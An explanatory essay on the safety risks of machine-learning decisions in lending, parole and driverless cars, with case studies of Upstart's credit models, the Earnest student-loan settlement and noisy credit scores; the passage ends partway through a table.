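# Safety risks of AI in high-impact decisions: loans, parole and robot control

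## When a model's error becomes a safety problem

A learned decision system combines a model fitted to past data with the rules, people and machinery that turn the model's output into a decision or a movement. Lenders use such systems to choose which applicants get credit. Prison services and parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend after release, and the makers of driverless cars and other robots use them to steer machines among people. Every such model makes errors. In many uses of machine learning, errors matter little. If a web portal puts the wrong news story at the top of the page, readers scroll past it. But an error of the same statistical size can deny a family a mortgage, keep someone in prison for years, or kill a pedestrian. Much of the difference lies in the deployment context, meaning what the output triggers, who can correct it and how fast, and how many people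 it affects at once.

### From data to action

A lender starts with a file of past borrowers, with their incomes, debts and jobs, and whether each of them repaid. A learning algorithm fits a model to the file, and the model gives each new applicant a score, typically a probability of default, such as 9 per cent. Before the score can affect the applicant, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the system or an official acts, which for a lender means refusing the loan. The applicant then gets a letter, a worse interest rate, or a conversation with a loan officer who may or may not have the power to overrule the software.

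Parole decisions follow the same steps, but more slowly. The data are records of former prisoners, including who returned to prison. A risk assessment tool scores a prisoner's chance of reoffending, and fixed cut-offs turn the score into a label such as "low" or "high". The parole board considers the label alongside the rest of the file and decides. If it refuses parole, that decision stands until the next hearing, which can be years away.

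In a driverless car, a model turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with probable identities and paths. Other software estimates the chance of a collision, and the car brakes if that chance exceeds a threshold. This process runs many times a second, and nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, describe a system that acts on case x if its score s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise does nothing. Such a system can raise a false alarm, predicting a bad event (a default, a new offence, a collision) that would not have happened, or it can miss one that does happen. Lowering τ reduces misses but increases false alarms, and no choice of τ eliminates both unless the scores separate the cases perfectly.

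### What "safety" means here

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) found that machine learning researchers had only loose, "I know it when I see it" notions of safety. They adopted a definition from the philosophy of engineering, in which safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes.

In this definition, a harm is an unwanted outcome whose effect on people exceeds some threshold of severity, so a badly compressed video does not count. Risk is the expected severity of unwanted outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, and it leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) illustrates the difference with a gambler at a roulette table, who decides under risk, and a guest choosing between two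 dinner parties, who decides under uncertainty.

Some decision theorists would put a probability on everything, as Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge, which would leave only risk to consider. Hansson gives a good reason to keep risk and uncertainty separate. In his example, a shipbuilder presents plans for an unsinkable ship, and a careful analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars per life saved. On expected cost alone, the ship should sail without them. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and everyone would drown if it were. The calculation can hardly include a reliable estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

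The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, uses a more conventional test. It combines the frequency of a harm with its severity, and a system counts as safe when the result falls below a level that society tolerates. In practice the two definitions differ less than they seem to, since the report also treats unfamiliar situations as a central problem for learned models. They diverge when a developer estimates a low failure rate on weak evidence. Such a system can pass the tolerable-risk test on paper while the uncertainty in Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition remains.

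Varshney and Alemzadeh's severity threshold can be hard to apply. They count loan approval as a safety matter but exclude an advertising system that shows someone a lower-paid job, because that harm is delayed and only hypothetical. The harm from a refused loan often develops slowly too. The difference seems to be one of degree, and for credit it depends a lot on what the applicant needed the money for.

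### Why a low average loss is not enough

Standard machine learning picks the model with the lowest average loss. Write X for the features of a case, Y for what actually happens, h for the model, and ℓ for a function that assigns a penalty to each combination of prediction and outcome. The expected loss is

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)] = \int\!\!\int \ell(h(x),y)\, f(x,y)\, dy\, dx$$

where f is the probability density of features and outcomes in the population. Nobody knows f, so the algorithm minimises the average over m training records instead:

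$$R_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

As m grows, the second quantity approaches the first, provided the records are independent draws from f. Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that this method automatically reduces the probability of expected harms, but they give three reasons why it does not address epistemic uncertainty.

The training records may come from a different population than the cases the model is later used on. If so, an average over those records converges to the wrong number as more are added. Statistical methods can correct for a known mismatch, but they require some knowledge of the new population, and often there is none.

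Even records from the right population can contain almost no examples of many kinds of cases. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, the data included one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. The model's output for such a person depends almost entirely on the kind of curve or rule its designers allowed it to fit. Because such cases are rare, errors on them barely change the average loss.

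The remaining reason is that an average describes a long run, and many users apply a model to only a few cases. If a model misses 2 per cent of the time, its miss rate over a million cases will be very close to 2 per cent. Over 20 independent cases, there is about a 6 per cent chance of two or more misses, which is at least five times the average rate. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the argument, Varshney (2016) concludes that if doctors will use a model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error.

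In most projects, the penalty ℓ measures only the distance between a prediction and the truth, for instance the squared difference, and ignores how errors affect people. Making it reflect those effects raises the question of whose interests to count. Varshney points out that a loan applicant wants approval whatever the prediction, the lender wants approval only for people who will repay, and society also wants fair treatment across groups. The usual loss function matches the lender's view.

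### Where the threshold comes from

The lender's view has the merit of being easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that an applicant defaults, G the lender's gain from a loan that the borrower repays, and L its loss from a default. Approving the loan is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. The lender should therefore refuse when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which rearranges to

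$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With G = 1,000 and L = 6,000, the threshold is 1,000/7,000, or about 14 per cent. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance of default will probably repay, but the lender would lose 400 on average by approving the loan, so it refuses.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general rule. Put a cost on each of the four possible results: a false alarm (FA), a miss (M), a correct prediction of the bad event (CB) and a correct prediction of the good one (CG). The system should act when the probability of the bad event exceeds

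$$p^* = \frac{c_{FA}-c_{CG}}{(c_{FA}-c_{CG})+(c_{M}-c_{CB})}$$

If a model is calibrated, the right decision threshold depends only on how harmful each kind of error is, not on how good the model otherwise is. Calibration means, for example, that about 30 per cent of the people to whom the model gives a 30 per cent risk have the outcome.

The condition fails easily. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for an open-source software library, uses a German data set of 1,000 borrowers in which accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one. The rule gives a threshold of 1/6, about 17 per cent, but an automatic search over thresholds selected 2 per cent. This is probably because the model's probabilities were too extreme, though with so few records chance may have played a part. Compared with the software's default of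 50 per cent, the new threshold cut the total cost on test cases from 232 units to 134 by labelling far more applicants as bad risks, many of whom would have repaid.

### One error table, two institutions

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and makes 20 misses and 80 false alarms. Its accuracy is 90 per cent wherever it runs.

| | Lender | Parole board |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misses | 20 × 6,000 = 120,000 lost on defaults | 20 new offences |
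| 80 false alarms | 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 in profit forgone | 80 people kept in prison who would not have offended |
| Total | 200,000 | No common unit |
| Losses outside the total | What refusal costs the 80 applicants; what default costs the 20 borrowers | How grave each offence was; how long each person stayed inside; the effect on families |

The lender's total of 200,000 is its shortfall from a single baseline, the amount it would have earned with perfect foresight. Elkan warns against adding up costs that start from different baselines, and uses the same German credit data as his example of the mistake. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants would have defaulted, the lender would have earned 900,000 with perfect foresight, but it earned 700,000. The system is profitable, and its accounts show no sign of failure.

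The 80 refused applicants enter the sum only as the lender's lost profit of 1,000 each. The sum leaves out anything they lost themselves, such as a house or a cheaper loan. If the lender tightens its threshold so that misses fall to 10 and false alarms rise to 130, its cost drops by 10,000 to 190,000, but it turns away 50 more people who would have repaid.

The parole board has no obvious way to weigh one row against the other. Flores and colleagues show that ranking models by accuracy treats both errors as equally harmful, which in criminal justice equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. A system with 80 misses and 20 false alarms would also be 90 per cent accurate, but it would cost the lender 500,000 and leave the parole board with four times as many new offences. Flores and colleagues used a language model to help survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences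 in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, American law professors Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to imagine being both a prisoner and a crime victim, and to say how much time in jail would be as bad as a given crime. The median respondent equated one day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. People who had experienced jail or crime gave similar answers.

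A month in jail harms the detained person equally whether or not he would have offended, so the threshold for detention becomes J/C, where J is the harm of the month and C is the harm of the crime. According to these answers, J equals C for an assault, so the probability of an assault during the month would have to reach 100 per cent before detention broke even. In the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, the chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month was 2.5 per cent, which means about 40 month-long detentions for each offence averted. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the professors' summary for a general audience in The Appeal, puts the harm done at 40 times the harm averted.

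These figures do not transfer directly to parole because they concern people awaiting trial, whom the law presumes innocent. Parole boards deal with convicted people still serving a sentence, whose liberty many would give less weight. Hypothetical survey choices are also a weak basis for policy. But a board that refuses parole because of a risk score has still accepted some trade-off between the prisoner's liberty and the harm that release might cause, even if no one has written it down.

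The table's 20 misses per 1,000 decisions would be unacceptable in a braking system, which at ten decisions a second makes 1,000 decisions in under two minutes. The National Academies note that a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the rules for safety-critical software aim for failure rates below one in a billion. They consider that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, so the rest of the vehicle has to make up the difference.

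### Shifted populations and missing outcomes

All these sums assume that somebody knows the error rates. Two problems with the data often make the assumption false.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose learned controller beat a Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it. Medical models trained on images from one make of scanner also lose accuracy on images from another.

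In lending, a shift can be invisible in the application forms. Suppose a model learned from years in which 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted, and a recession pushes the rate to 20 per cent. Elkan's formula for this situation assumes that only the overall rate has changed, and that defaulters and repayers each look the same on paper as before. An applicant whom the model scores at 8 per cent then has a true risk of about 16 per cent. Because the score is below the 14 per cent threshold, the lender approves a loan it should refuse. The lender needs the new default rate to correct the score, but it learns that rate only as the loans go bad.

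Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who were approved or released, so the data do not show which refusals were wrong. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem in bail decisions. A court learns whether a released defendant appears for trial, absconds or commits a crime, but it never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Banks likewise do not learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so testing a credit model only on approved applicants misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

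A real lender can therefore count the 20 misses in the error table, because those borrowers stop paying, but not the 80 false alarms. Statistical methods can fill in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), they all rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. Retraining on new data may not help either. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the deployed model accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type has the good outcome. Each round of retraining on the accepted group moves the model towards the most extreme setting available, because the data contain no bad outcomes to counter this.

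By contrast, when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, engineers can usually find the bag in the sensor recordings.

### Four engineering strategies

Engineers had ways of coping with unknown dangers long before machine learning. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four categories. Varshney and Alemzadeh then applied these categories to machine learning models.

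*Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, this means using a model simple enough for people to read and limiting it to features that plausibly cause the outcome. The IBM resignation project used readable rules for this reason. By reading them, the team found that some predictions relied on contracts that tied staff to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company, a pattern that would not hold in future. Models restricted in this way may be less accurate on the original data.

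*Safety reserves are* spare capacity, such as a bridge's ability to carry twice its maximum expected load. A driverless car that meets an object it cannot identify can slow down and leave more room. As a statistical version of this idea, the National Academies propose training models so that risk stays below the tolerated level across a range of possible populations, not just the one in the training data.

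A *safe fail* mechanism keeps a system harmless when it breaks down. The classic example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep. A learned model can fail safely by declining to predict and passing the case to a person. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, develops methods for such abstention and also shows how someone could abuse it to deny people a service, by making a model report false uncertainty. Models commonly abstain when a score is close to the threshold, but Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a score far from the threshold may be just as baseless where data is sparse. They would therefore send every rare combination of features to a human. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, no human can take over, and the only option left is to stop the machine in some reasonable way.

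*Procedural safeguards*, such as audits, operator training and posted warnings, lie outside the core design. For learned models, Varshney and Alemzadeh add publishing both code and data. Outsiders can find hazards by reading open source code, but they also need the data, because a learned system's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its software.

### Do costly errors go with greater uncertainty?

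Varshney and Alemzadeh claim that applications in which errors do more harm also tend to involve more uncertainty. They discuss loans to poor households in rural India and surgical robots as applications where errors do serious harm, and web advertising and spam filters as ones where errors do little. Varshney had earlier argued the point at more length, conceding that harm and uncertainty need not go together in principle but giving practical reasons why they tend to. A web portal can train on billions of clicks, test changes on live traffic and average its results over millions of users. A model for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing usually has fewer records, often of doubtful relevance, and makes fewer predictions.

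If this is right, the standard method is weakest where people most need it to work. But the two researchers support the claim only with a handful of examples they chose themselves, and they measured neither harm nor uncertainty. The pattern may also have weakened since 2016 because more data is available. A large online lender can have millions of repayment records, and a fleet of driverless cars can log more miles in a week than a person drives in a lifetime, though a single bad error can still do as much harm as before. The claim implies that most serious failures will come from situations that the training data covered poorly or not at all. A severe harm whose probability the operator already knew and had accepted would be evidence against it.

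## Upstart: a lending model in a changed economy

Upstart is an American company that arranges consumer loans, mostly unsecured personal loans, funded by banks, credit unions and investment funds. Its models price the loans and approve most of them without human review. By mid-2022 the company expected its loans from 2021 and early 2022 to earn far less than their target returns. Borrowers were defaulting more often now that pandemic support had ended and prices and interest rates were rising. Upstart has published a good deal about what happened, though nearly all the figures are its own estimates.

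### From application to investor

The models use thousands of variables about the borrower and the loan, including education and work history as well as the usual credit file. According to Upstart (2026), they estimate how likely the borrower is to be up to date, behind on payments or in default in each month of the loan. Those estimates give a forecast of the loan's payments, and the interest rate has to be high enough for the forecast payments to yield the buyer's target return. Banks and credit unions issue the loans and, according to an Upstart filing, can limit which kinds they make.

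Upstart's platform handled 983,370 loans in the first half of 2026, 91 per cent of them without intervention by anyone at the company, according to its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator. By value, institutional investors bought 61 per cent of the loans, banks and credit unions kept or bought 31 per cent, and Upstart held 8 per cent. The chief executive, Girouard, explained in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (2022) that partner banks usually keep the loans to safer borrowers, while the riskier loans go to institutional investors.

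Upstart makes most of its money from fees, which accounted for $348 million of its $365 million revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It earns most of these fees by arranging loans, before anyone knows whether the borrowers will repay.

### The loans of 2021 and early 2022

In 2020 the US government sent households large stimulus payments, and defaults on Upstart's loans fell to about half the forecast level. When the support ended in late 2021, defaults rose. In August 2022 Upstart (2022) published the target return for each quarter's loans since 2018, alongside the return it expected by then. The whole-year rows below are simple averages of the four quarters.

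| Loans made in | Target return per year | Return expected in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 8.0% | 11.9% |
| 2020 | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Q1 2021 | 8.4% | 8.2% |
| Q2 2021 | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Q3 2021 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| Q4 2021 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Q1 2022 | 7.4% | 5.2% |

For loans made in the last quarter of 2021, even the company's optimistic scenario gave a return of only 4.3 per cent. These were forecasts for loans less than a year old, not final results. The credit summary in the 2026 filing doesn't cover these loans, because it starts with loans from the second quarter of 2023.

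The earlier rows contain errors too. Loans from 2020 were on course to beat their target by more than 3 points, largely because fewer people defaulted than the models had forecast. Investors gained from that error, while borrowers paid higher interest than their risk turned out to justify.

Upstart pointed out that an investor who had put equal sums into every quarter's loans could still expect 9.8 per cent a year. But its lending grew steeply in 2021, so more money went into the weak quarters than the strong ones. Upstart also noted that an index of high-yield bonds had returned only 2.9 per cent a year over the period. That comparison is weak because the bond figure includes the fall in market prices as interest rates rose, while the loan figure is a forecast of payments.

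According to Girouard, the loans that partner banks had kept from each quarter between 2018 and the end of 2021 were still on course to meet their targets. The shortfall therefore fell on institutional investors, and it was probably larger for them than the averages in the table suggest.

Some of those investors were protected. In a securitisation, a company pools loans and sells notes that are repaid from the borrowers' payments, and losses reach the safest notes last. The rating agency KBRA (2025) reported that the last rated notes from Upstart's April 2021 deal had been repaid in full, and other KBRA notices, including KBRA (2026), reported the same for the September and November 2021 deals. The losses in those pools must have fallen on whoever held the unrated remainder. In an early 2026 review, KBRA raised some ratings but expected one class of notes from another deal to lose most of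 its principal.

Earning 3 per cent instead of 8 is a disappointment for an investment fund, but hardly a harm in the sense that matters for safety. The borrowers who defaulted may have fared worse, with debt collectors to deal with and damaged credit records, but the return figures don't measure these harms. A letter in Upstart's 2021 annual report quoted a colleague as saying that no loan that defaults should have been offered. By that standard, the extra defaults were also failures towards the borrowers.

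### Ranking borrowers and setting the level

A credit model can rank borrowers in the wrong order, so that people it rates as safe default more often than people it rates as risky. It can also rank them correctly but misjudge how many will default overall. Upstart's 2025 annual report refers to these two tasks as "separating and calibrating risk". An investor who sees only that defaults have exceeded the forecast may not be able to tell which failure occurred.

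Take three groups of 1,000 borrowers who each borrow the same amount for one year, and suppose that those who default repay nothing. If p is the forecast chance of default and the investor wants a return of 8 per cent, the interest rate r has to satisfy

$$(1-p)(1+r) = 1.08$$

For forecast default rates of 2, 6 and 12 per cent, the interest rates are 10.2, 14.9 and 22.7 per cent. The example then assumes that the economy worsens and every group defaults one and a half times as often as forecast. For comparison, the last two columns show a model that predicts total defaults correctly but sorts borrowers poorly by risk.

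| Group | Forecast defaults | Defaults in a worse economy | Return | Defaults with bad sorting | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 20 | 30 | 6.9% | 60 | 3.6% |
| Medium risk | 60 | 90 | 4.6% | 60 | 8.0% |
| High risk | 120 | 180 | 0.6% | 80 | 12.9% |
| All | 200 | 300 | 4.0% | 200 | 8.2% |

In the worse economy, the ranking remains perfect, with the high-risk group still defaulting six times as often as the low-risk group, but the average return halves. The high-risk loans lose the most because a 50% increase in defaults adds many more defaults in that group. An investor who held only the low-risk loans would see too many defaults whether the model had misjudged the overall default level or sorted borrowers badly. Multiplying every forecast by 1.5 would correct the level, but fixing bad sorting would require a better model.

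A large portfolio does not protect a lender from misjudging the overall level of risk. Mistakes about individual borrowers tend to cancel out over two million loans, but a downturn raises the risk of nearly all the loans at once.

Upstart's evidence that its ranking held up comes from loans made between 2018 and 2021. Borrowers in its riskiest grade defaulted at 11.5 per cent a year, about 16 times the 0.7 per cent rate in its safest grade. When the same borrowers were sorted by FICO score, the standard American credit score, default rates ranged only from 3.6 to 10.7 per cent. The company also reported steady gains in AUC, a measure of how well a model separates high-risk from low-risk loans. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if every forecast were half the true figure. When Girouard wrote in August 2022 that the model had "never been more accurate", he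 may have been right about the ranking, but buyers of recent loans were losing money because the model's default forecasts were too low overall.

The comparison with FICO makes Upstart look better than it should, because it covers only applicants Upstart's platform had approved. Those with low FICO scores got loans only if their other details looked good, which narrows the gap between the FICO bands. The figures also pool four years, so if the model got worse at ranking borrowers only in late 2021, the change could be hard to see.

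Upstart attributed most of the rise in defaults to the return of pre-stimulus default rates and to a change in the credit risk of its borrowers. These are different kinds of distribution shift. If more high-risk people apply but their risk shows in their data, a sound model will set higher rates for them. If people with the same data as before become more likely to default, the model's forecasts will be too low, as in the earlier example of a recession. The near-normal results of the safer, bank-held loans are reasonably consistent with a model that underestimated defaults overall. They could also be consistent with a model that had become worse at ranking its riskier applicants. Distinguishing between these explanations would require default rates by grade for the 2021 loans alone.

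### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

Everyone knew the stimulus would end, and Upstart has said it expected defaults to rise afterwards. But returns did not stay near their targets, so the loan prices cannot have allowed for the whole rise. The targets had also fallen just before the risk grew, from 9.7 per cent for loans made in the third quarter of 2020 to 7.5 per cent for those made at the end of 2021.

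The size of the change was harder to foresee. Girouard argued that no one could realistically expect the model to predict major economic events or policy changes, and that the aim was instead to react fastest and to meet targets on average over a full cycle. That is a fair point about forecasting, but a fast reaction helps only with new loans. A personal loan typically runs for three or five years at a fixed interest rate, and by Upstart's account a default comes three to five months after the first missed payment. In its 2021 annual report, Upstart had called a turn in the economy "an opportunity for our AI models to learn", but the models would learn from defaults on loans that other people had funded.

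A lender could have left a wider margin for error. In August 2022, Upstart announced that it had calibrated its model for an economy much worse than that of 2014 to 2019. Doing so a year earlier would have raised rates and reduced the number of loans, hurting both Upstart, which is paid by volume, and applicants who would have repaid.

Lenders using conventional scores faced the same economy. A FICO score mainly ranks borrowers, so a bank that relies on it still has to estimate the overall level of default. Upstart cited industry data from dv01 and TransUnion in which late payments on personal loans, credit cards and car loans fell quickly in early 2021, then returned to their old levels or higher in 2022. This suggests that the shift had little to do with machine learning. The data do not show that other lenders did as badly, because a bank that saw the same rise in late payments but had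 priced its loans more cautiously could still have met its target return. A proper comparison would need target and actual returns for similar borrowers, and the industry charts show only late payments. Upstart's exposure probably came more from thin margins on riskier borrowers than from the type of model.

### The Upstart Macro Index

In March 2023, after the troubled loans had gone out, Upstart (2023) launched a monthly index intended to separate the effect of the economy from the risk of individual borrowers. The co-founder Paul Gu explained the idea in Upstart's *Leaders in Lending*, a podcast: if a company kept lending to the same group of people in different periods, how much would their rate of late payment change? In symbols,

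$$\text{UMI}_t = \frac{\text{default rate of a fixed pool of borrowers in period } t}{\text{long-run average default rate of that pool}}$$

No such fixed pool exists, so Upstart estimates the ratio with a model that includes the calendar date as a variable. It keeps the borrower's details constant and changes only the date to find how much of the risk the model attributes to the economy. A reading of 1.25 means 25 per cent more defaults than the long-run average.

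The published index is a simplified version of the methods Upstart uses to adjust its forecasts, but it shows how an adjustment affects applicants. The medium-risk borrower in the example above has a 6 per cent chance of default. When the index is 1.5, this rises to 9 per cent, and the interest rate needed for an 8 per cent return rises from 14.9 to 18.7 per cent. Some applicants will turn down the more expensive loan, and others will now be too risky to get an offer.

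The index describes present conditions, and Upstart acknowledges that it cannot accurately forecast future ones. If the index rises well above its level when a loan was made, the loan will typically do worse than planned. The index may also reflect more than the economy. If this year's applicants are riskier in a way that the borrower data miss, for example because more of them have taken out other loans at the same time, the model would attribute the extra risk to the date, and the index would rise. Upstart says that thousands of variables are enough to control for such changes.

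According to the Upstart (2026) log of readings, the index stood between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025 and at 1.39 in January 2026, when US unemployment was 4.3 per cent. By November it had reached 1.53. Low household savings are a plausible cause, since the savings rate was only 3.6 per cent in December 2025, but outsiders cannot check how much of the excess comes from the economy. Upstart also revised its early estimates, cutting the March reading from 1.42 to 1.37 in May 2026. In July it announced that it would stop revising published readings except to correct errors or after a major upgrade.

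### Loans made since 2023

Loan returns did not recover to target immediately after the index appeared. As of June 2026, Upstart expected five of its twelve quarterly batches of personal loans from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 to fall short. Four of those came in the first year after the index appeared, and the other was from the last quarter of 2024. The company expected equal investments in all twelve to earn about 10.8 per cent a year after servicing fees, in line with the target. It attributes the improvement to more cautious lending, a steadier economy and better models. Because all three changed together, we cannot tell from the results how much the models contributed, and the newest loans have little repayment history.

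Upstart now shares more of the losses. More than half of the money for its loans comes through longer-term commitments and arrangements in which it invests alongside the buyers. Its stakes in these arrangements were worth $546 million at the end of June 2026. It calculated that a 10 per cent rise in expected loan losses would cut their value by $105 million, compared with its net income of about $10 million in the first half of the year. On average, expected losses on the loans behind these stakes were about 1 per cent above the original forecast, which is good calibration if the estimates are right. But the average is weighted by each stake's current value, so pools that have done badly count for less.

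Buyers of notes still demand a lot of protection against losses. KBRA put the initial protection for the safest notes in an April 2026 deal at 66 per cent.

In 2025 the models erred in the other direction. Upstart received more than 2 million applications in the third quarter, but its models responded to signs of economic trouble by raising interest rates and approving fewer people. Upstart (2025) told investors that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 to 20.6 per cent. Had the share not fallen, there would have been roughly 66,000 more loans. The company called the episode a "speed bump" and saw no material decline in borrowers' credit. An analyst at Citizens bank said in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) that such misreadings added uncertainty about whether Upstart could deliver the returns it advertised. Refused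 or discouraged applicants bore some of the harm from this false alarm, whereas the missed downturn of 2021 had mainly hurt investors.

### The shareholder suits

Shareholders first sued in May 2022. According to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of such cases, they alleged that Upstart had failed to disclose that its model could not adequately account for economic factors such as interest rates. When interest rates rise, investors want higher returns, so a loan priced under the old rates is harder to sell even if the default forecast is correct. The shareholders said this made it likely that Upstart would have to fund loans itself.

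They withdrew that suit in July 2022, and a related one went ahead in Ohio. In September 2023 Judge Algenon Marbley let the claims about the AI model proceed but rejected some others, as reported in Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors’ AI Suit* (2023). He also dismissed the claims against Third Point, an early investor that had sold its shares. Third Point's lawyers at Willkie (2023) put the damages sought at more than $2.2 billion.

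The court certified the case as a class action in March 2025, and in September it allowed an amended complaint that brought Third Point back in. Third Point again asked for dismissal, and by August 2026 the court had not set a hearing on the request. Shareholders have also brought seven suits on the company's behalf against its directors and executives, and the courts have put all of them on hold. Upstart says the remaining claims in the main case have no merit and intends to fight them. The main legal question is whether Upstart's statements misled investors, so the company might not be liable even if its model forecast badly.

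In April 2026 another shareholder, Anthony Dunn, sued in California over the 2025 episode. He alleges that Model 22, the version at issue, was too conservative and overreacted to bad economic signs, which reduced approvals and revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026). Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents shareholders, notes that the share price fell 9.71 per cent when Upstart disclosed the problem.

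## Earnest and the mortgage experiments: applicants wrongly refused

Losses on Upstart's bad loans appeared in its investors' accounts, but wrong refusals leave no comparable record, so most of the evidence on them is indirect. It includes one state investigation, some economists' estimates, and a series of experiments in which researchers changed a single detail of a loan application to see whether the decision changed.

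### The Earnest settlement

Earnest, a California-based company, makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over how it chose borrowers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office said in a press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), that Earnest's AI models "could lead to disparate harm" to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The details are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that the two sides filed in court.

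Earnest screened applications in three stages. In the first two, it used "knockout rules" to refuse anyone who failed a fixed condition, and in the third it calculated a risk score. Until June 2023, it used one knockout rule to refuse every non-citizen without a green card, the US permit for permanent residence. Earnest applied this rule before applicants had submitted a full application, so it refused them without estimating whether they could repay.

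The other main dispute concerned the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often each college's former students default on their loans. A nurse from a college with a high rate would score lower than a nurse with the same income and debts from a college with a low rate, even if she had never missed a payment. The Attorney General alleged that using the rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The agreement doesn't specify how large the difference was or how many people lost a loan because of it. Earnest had dropped the rate from its refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

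Staff chose that model's variables and weights according to what they thought would predict default, so it was hardly machine learning. Until 2018 underwriters could also override its recommendations, and might offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. Their written guidance listed factors over five pages but didn't explain how to balance them. According to the Attorney General, Earnest later designed its model for new student loans at least partly to replicate the refinancing decisions. A model built that way would reproduce the underwriters' prejudices along with whatever they knew about repayment.

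The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. Company policy required a written certificate that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one.

Some refusal notices were wrong too. Employees had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times left out educational inputs that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee who couldn't inspect the scoring model had to work out why it had refused the application. An applicant who lost points because of her college could have received a letter giving a different reason, and spent months fixing the wrong problem.

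Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and knockout rules every year, and keep an inventory of them and records of each automated decision for four years. It must use interpretable models and check that every refusal notice gives accurate reasons. It can no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a school's rank as an input, or automatically refuse applicants for lacking a green card.

Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation of the law. It settled, saying it wanted to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement money went to the state, and the Attorney General could decide whether to pass any of it on to consumers. The agreement doesn't require Earnest to reconsider the applicants it refused.

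### Wrong refusals without a biased rule

Student lenders presumably find school data useful because young applicants often have short credit histories. Banning those data removes one source of error but leaves the lender with a thin file, a credit report with few loans or few years of history.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how thin credit files affect mortgage applicants. They linked credit reports on 50 million Americans to property records and demographic data, then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted later defaults. To get round selective labels, they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. The score's AUC was 7 to 9 per cent lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

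This kind of error doesn't require the score to be too low on average. Suppose each applicant has a true quality q, an index of ability to repay, with mean m and variance σ² among applicants. The lender sees only a score s, which equals q plus random noise with variance τ². If both are normally distributed, the lender's best estimate of the applicant's quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}(s-m)$$

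As the noise grows, the fraction shrinks, and the estimate moves towards the average applicant. A high score based on a thin credit file therefore raises the estimate less than the same score based on a thick one.

For example, suppose quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated quality is at least 55. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 for thick files and 11 for thin ones. That ratio of 2.2 is Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants compared with others. The other numbers are invented.

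| | Score needed | Approval chance if true quality is 60 | Approval chance if true quality is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick file | 56.3 | 77% | 11% |
| Thin file, same cut-off | 56.3 | 63% | 28% |
| Thin file, cut-off allows for noise | 61.1 | 46% | 16% |

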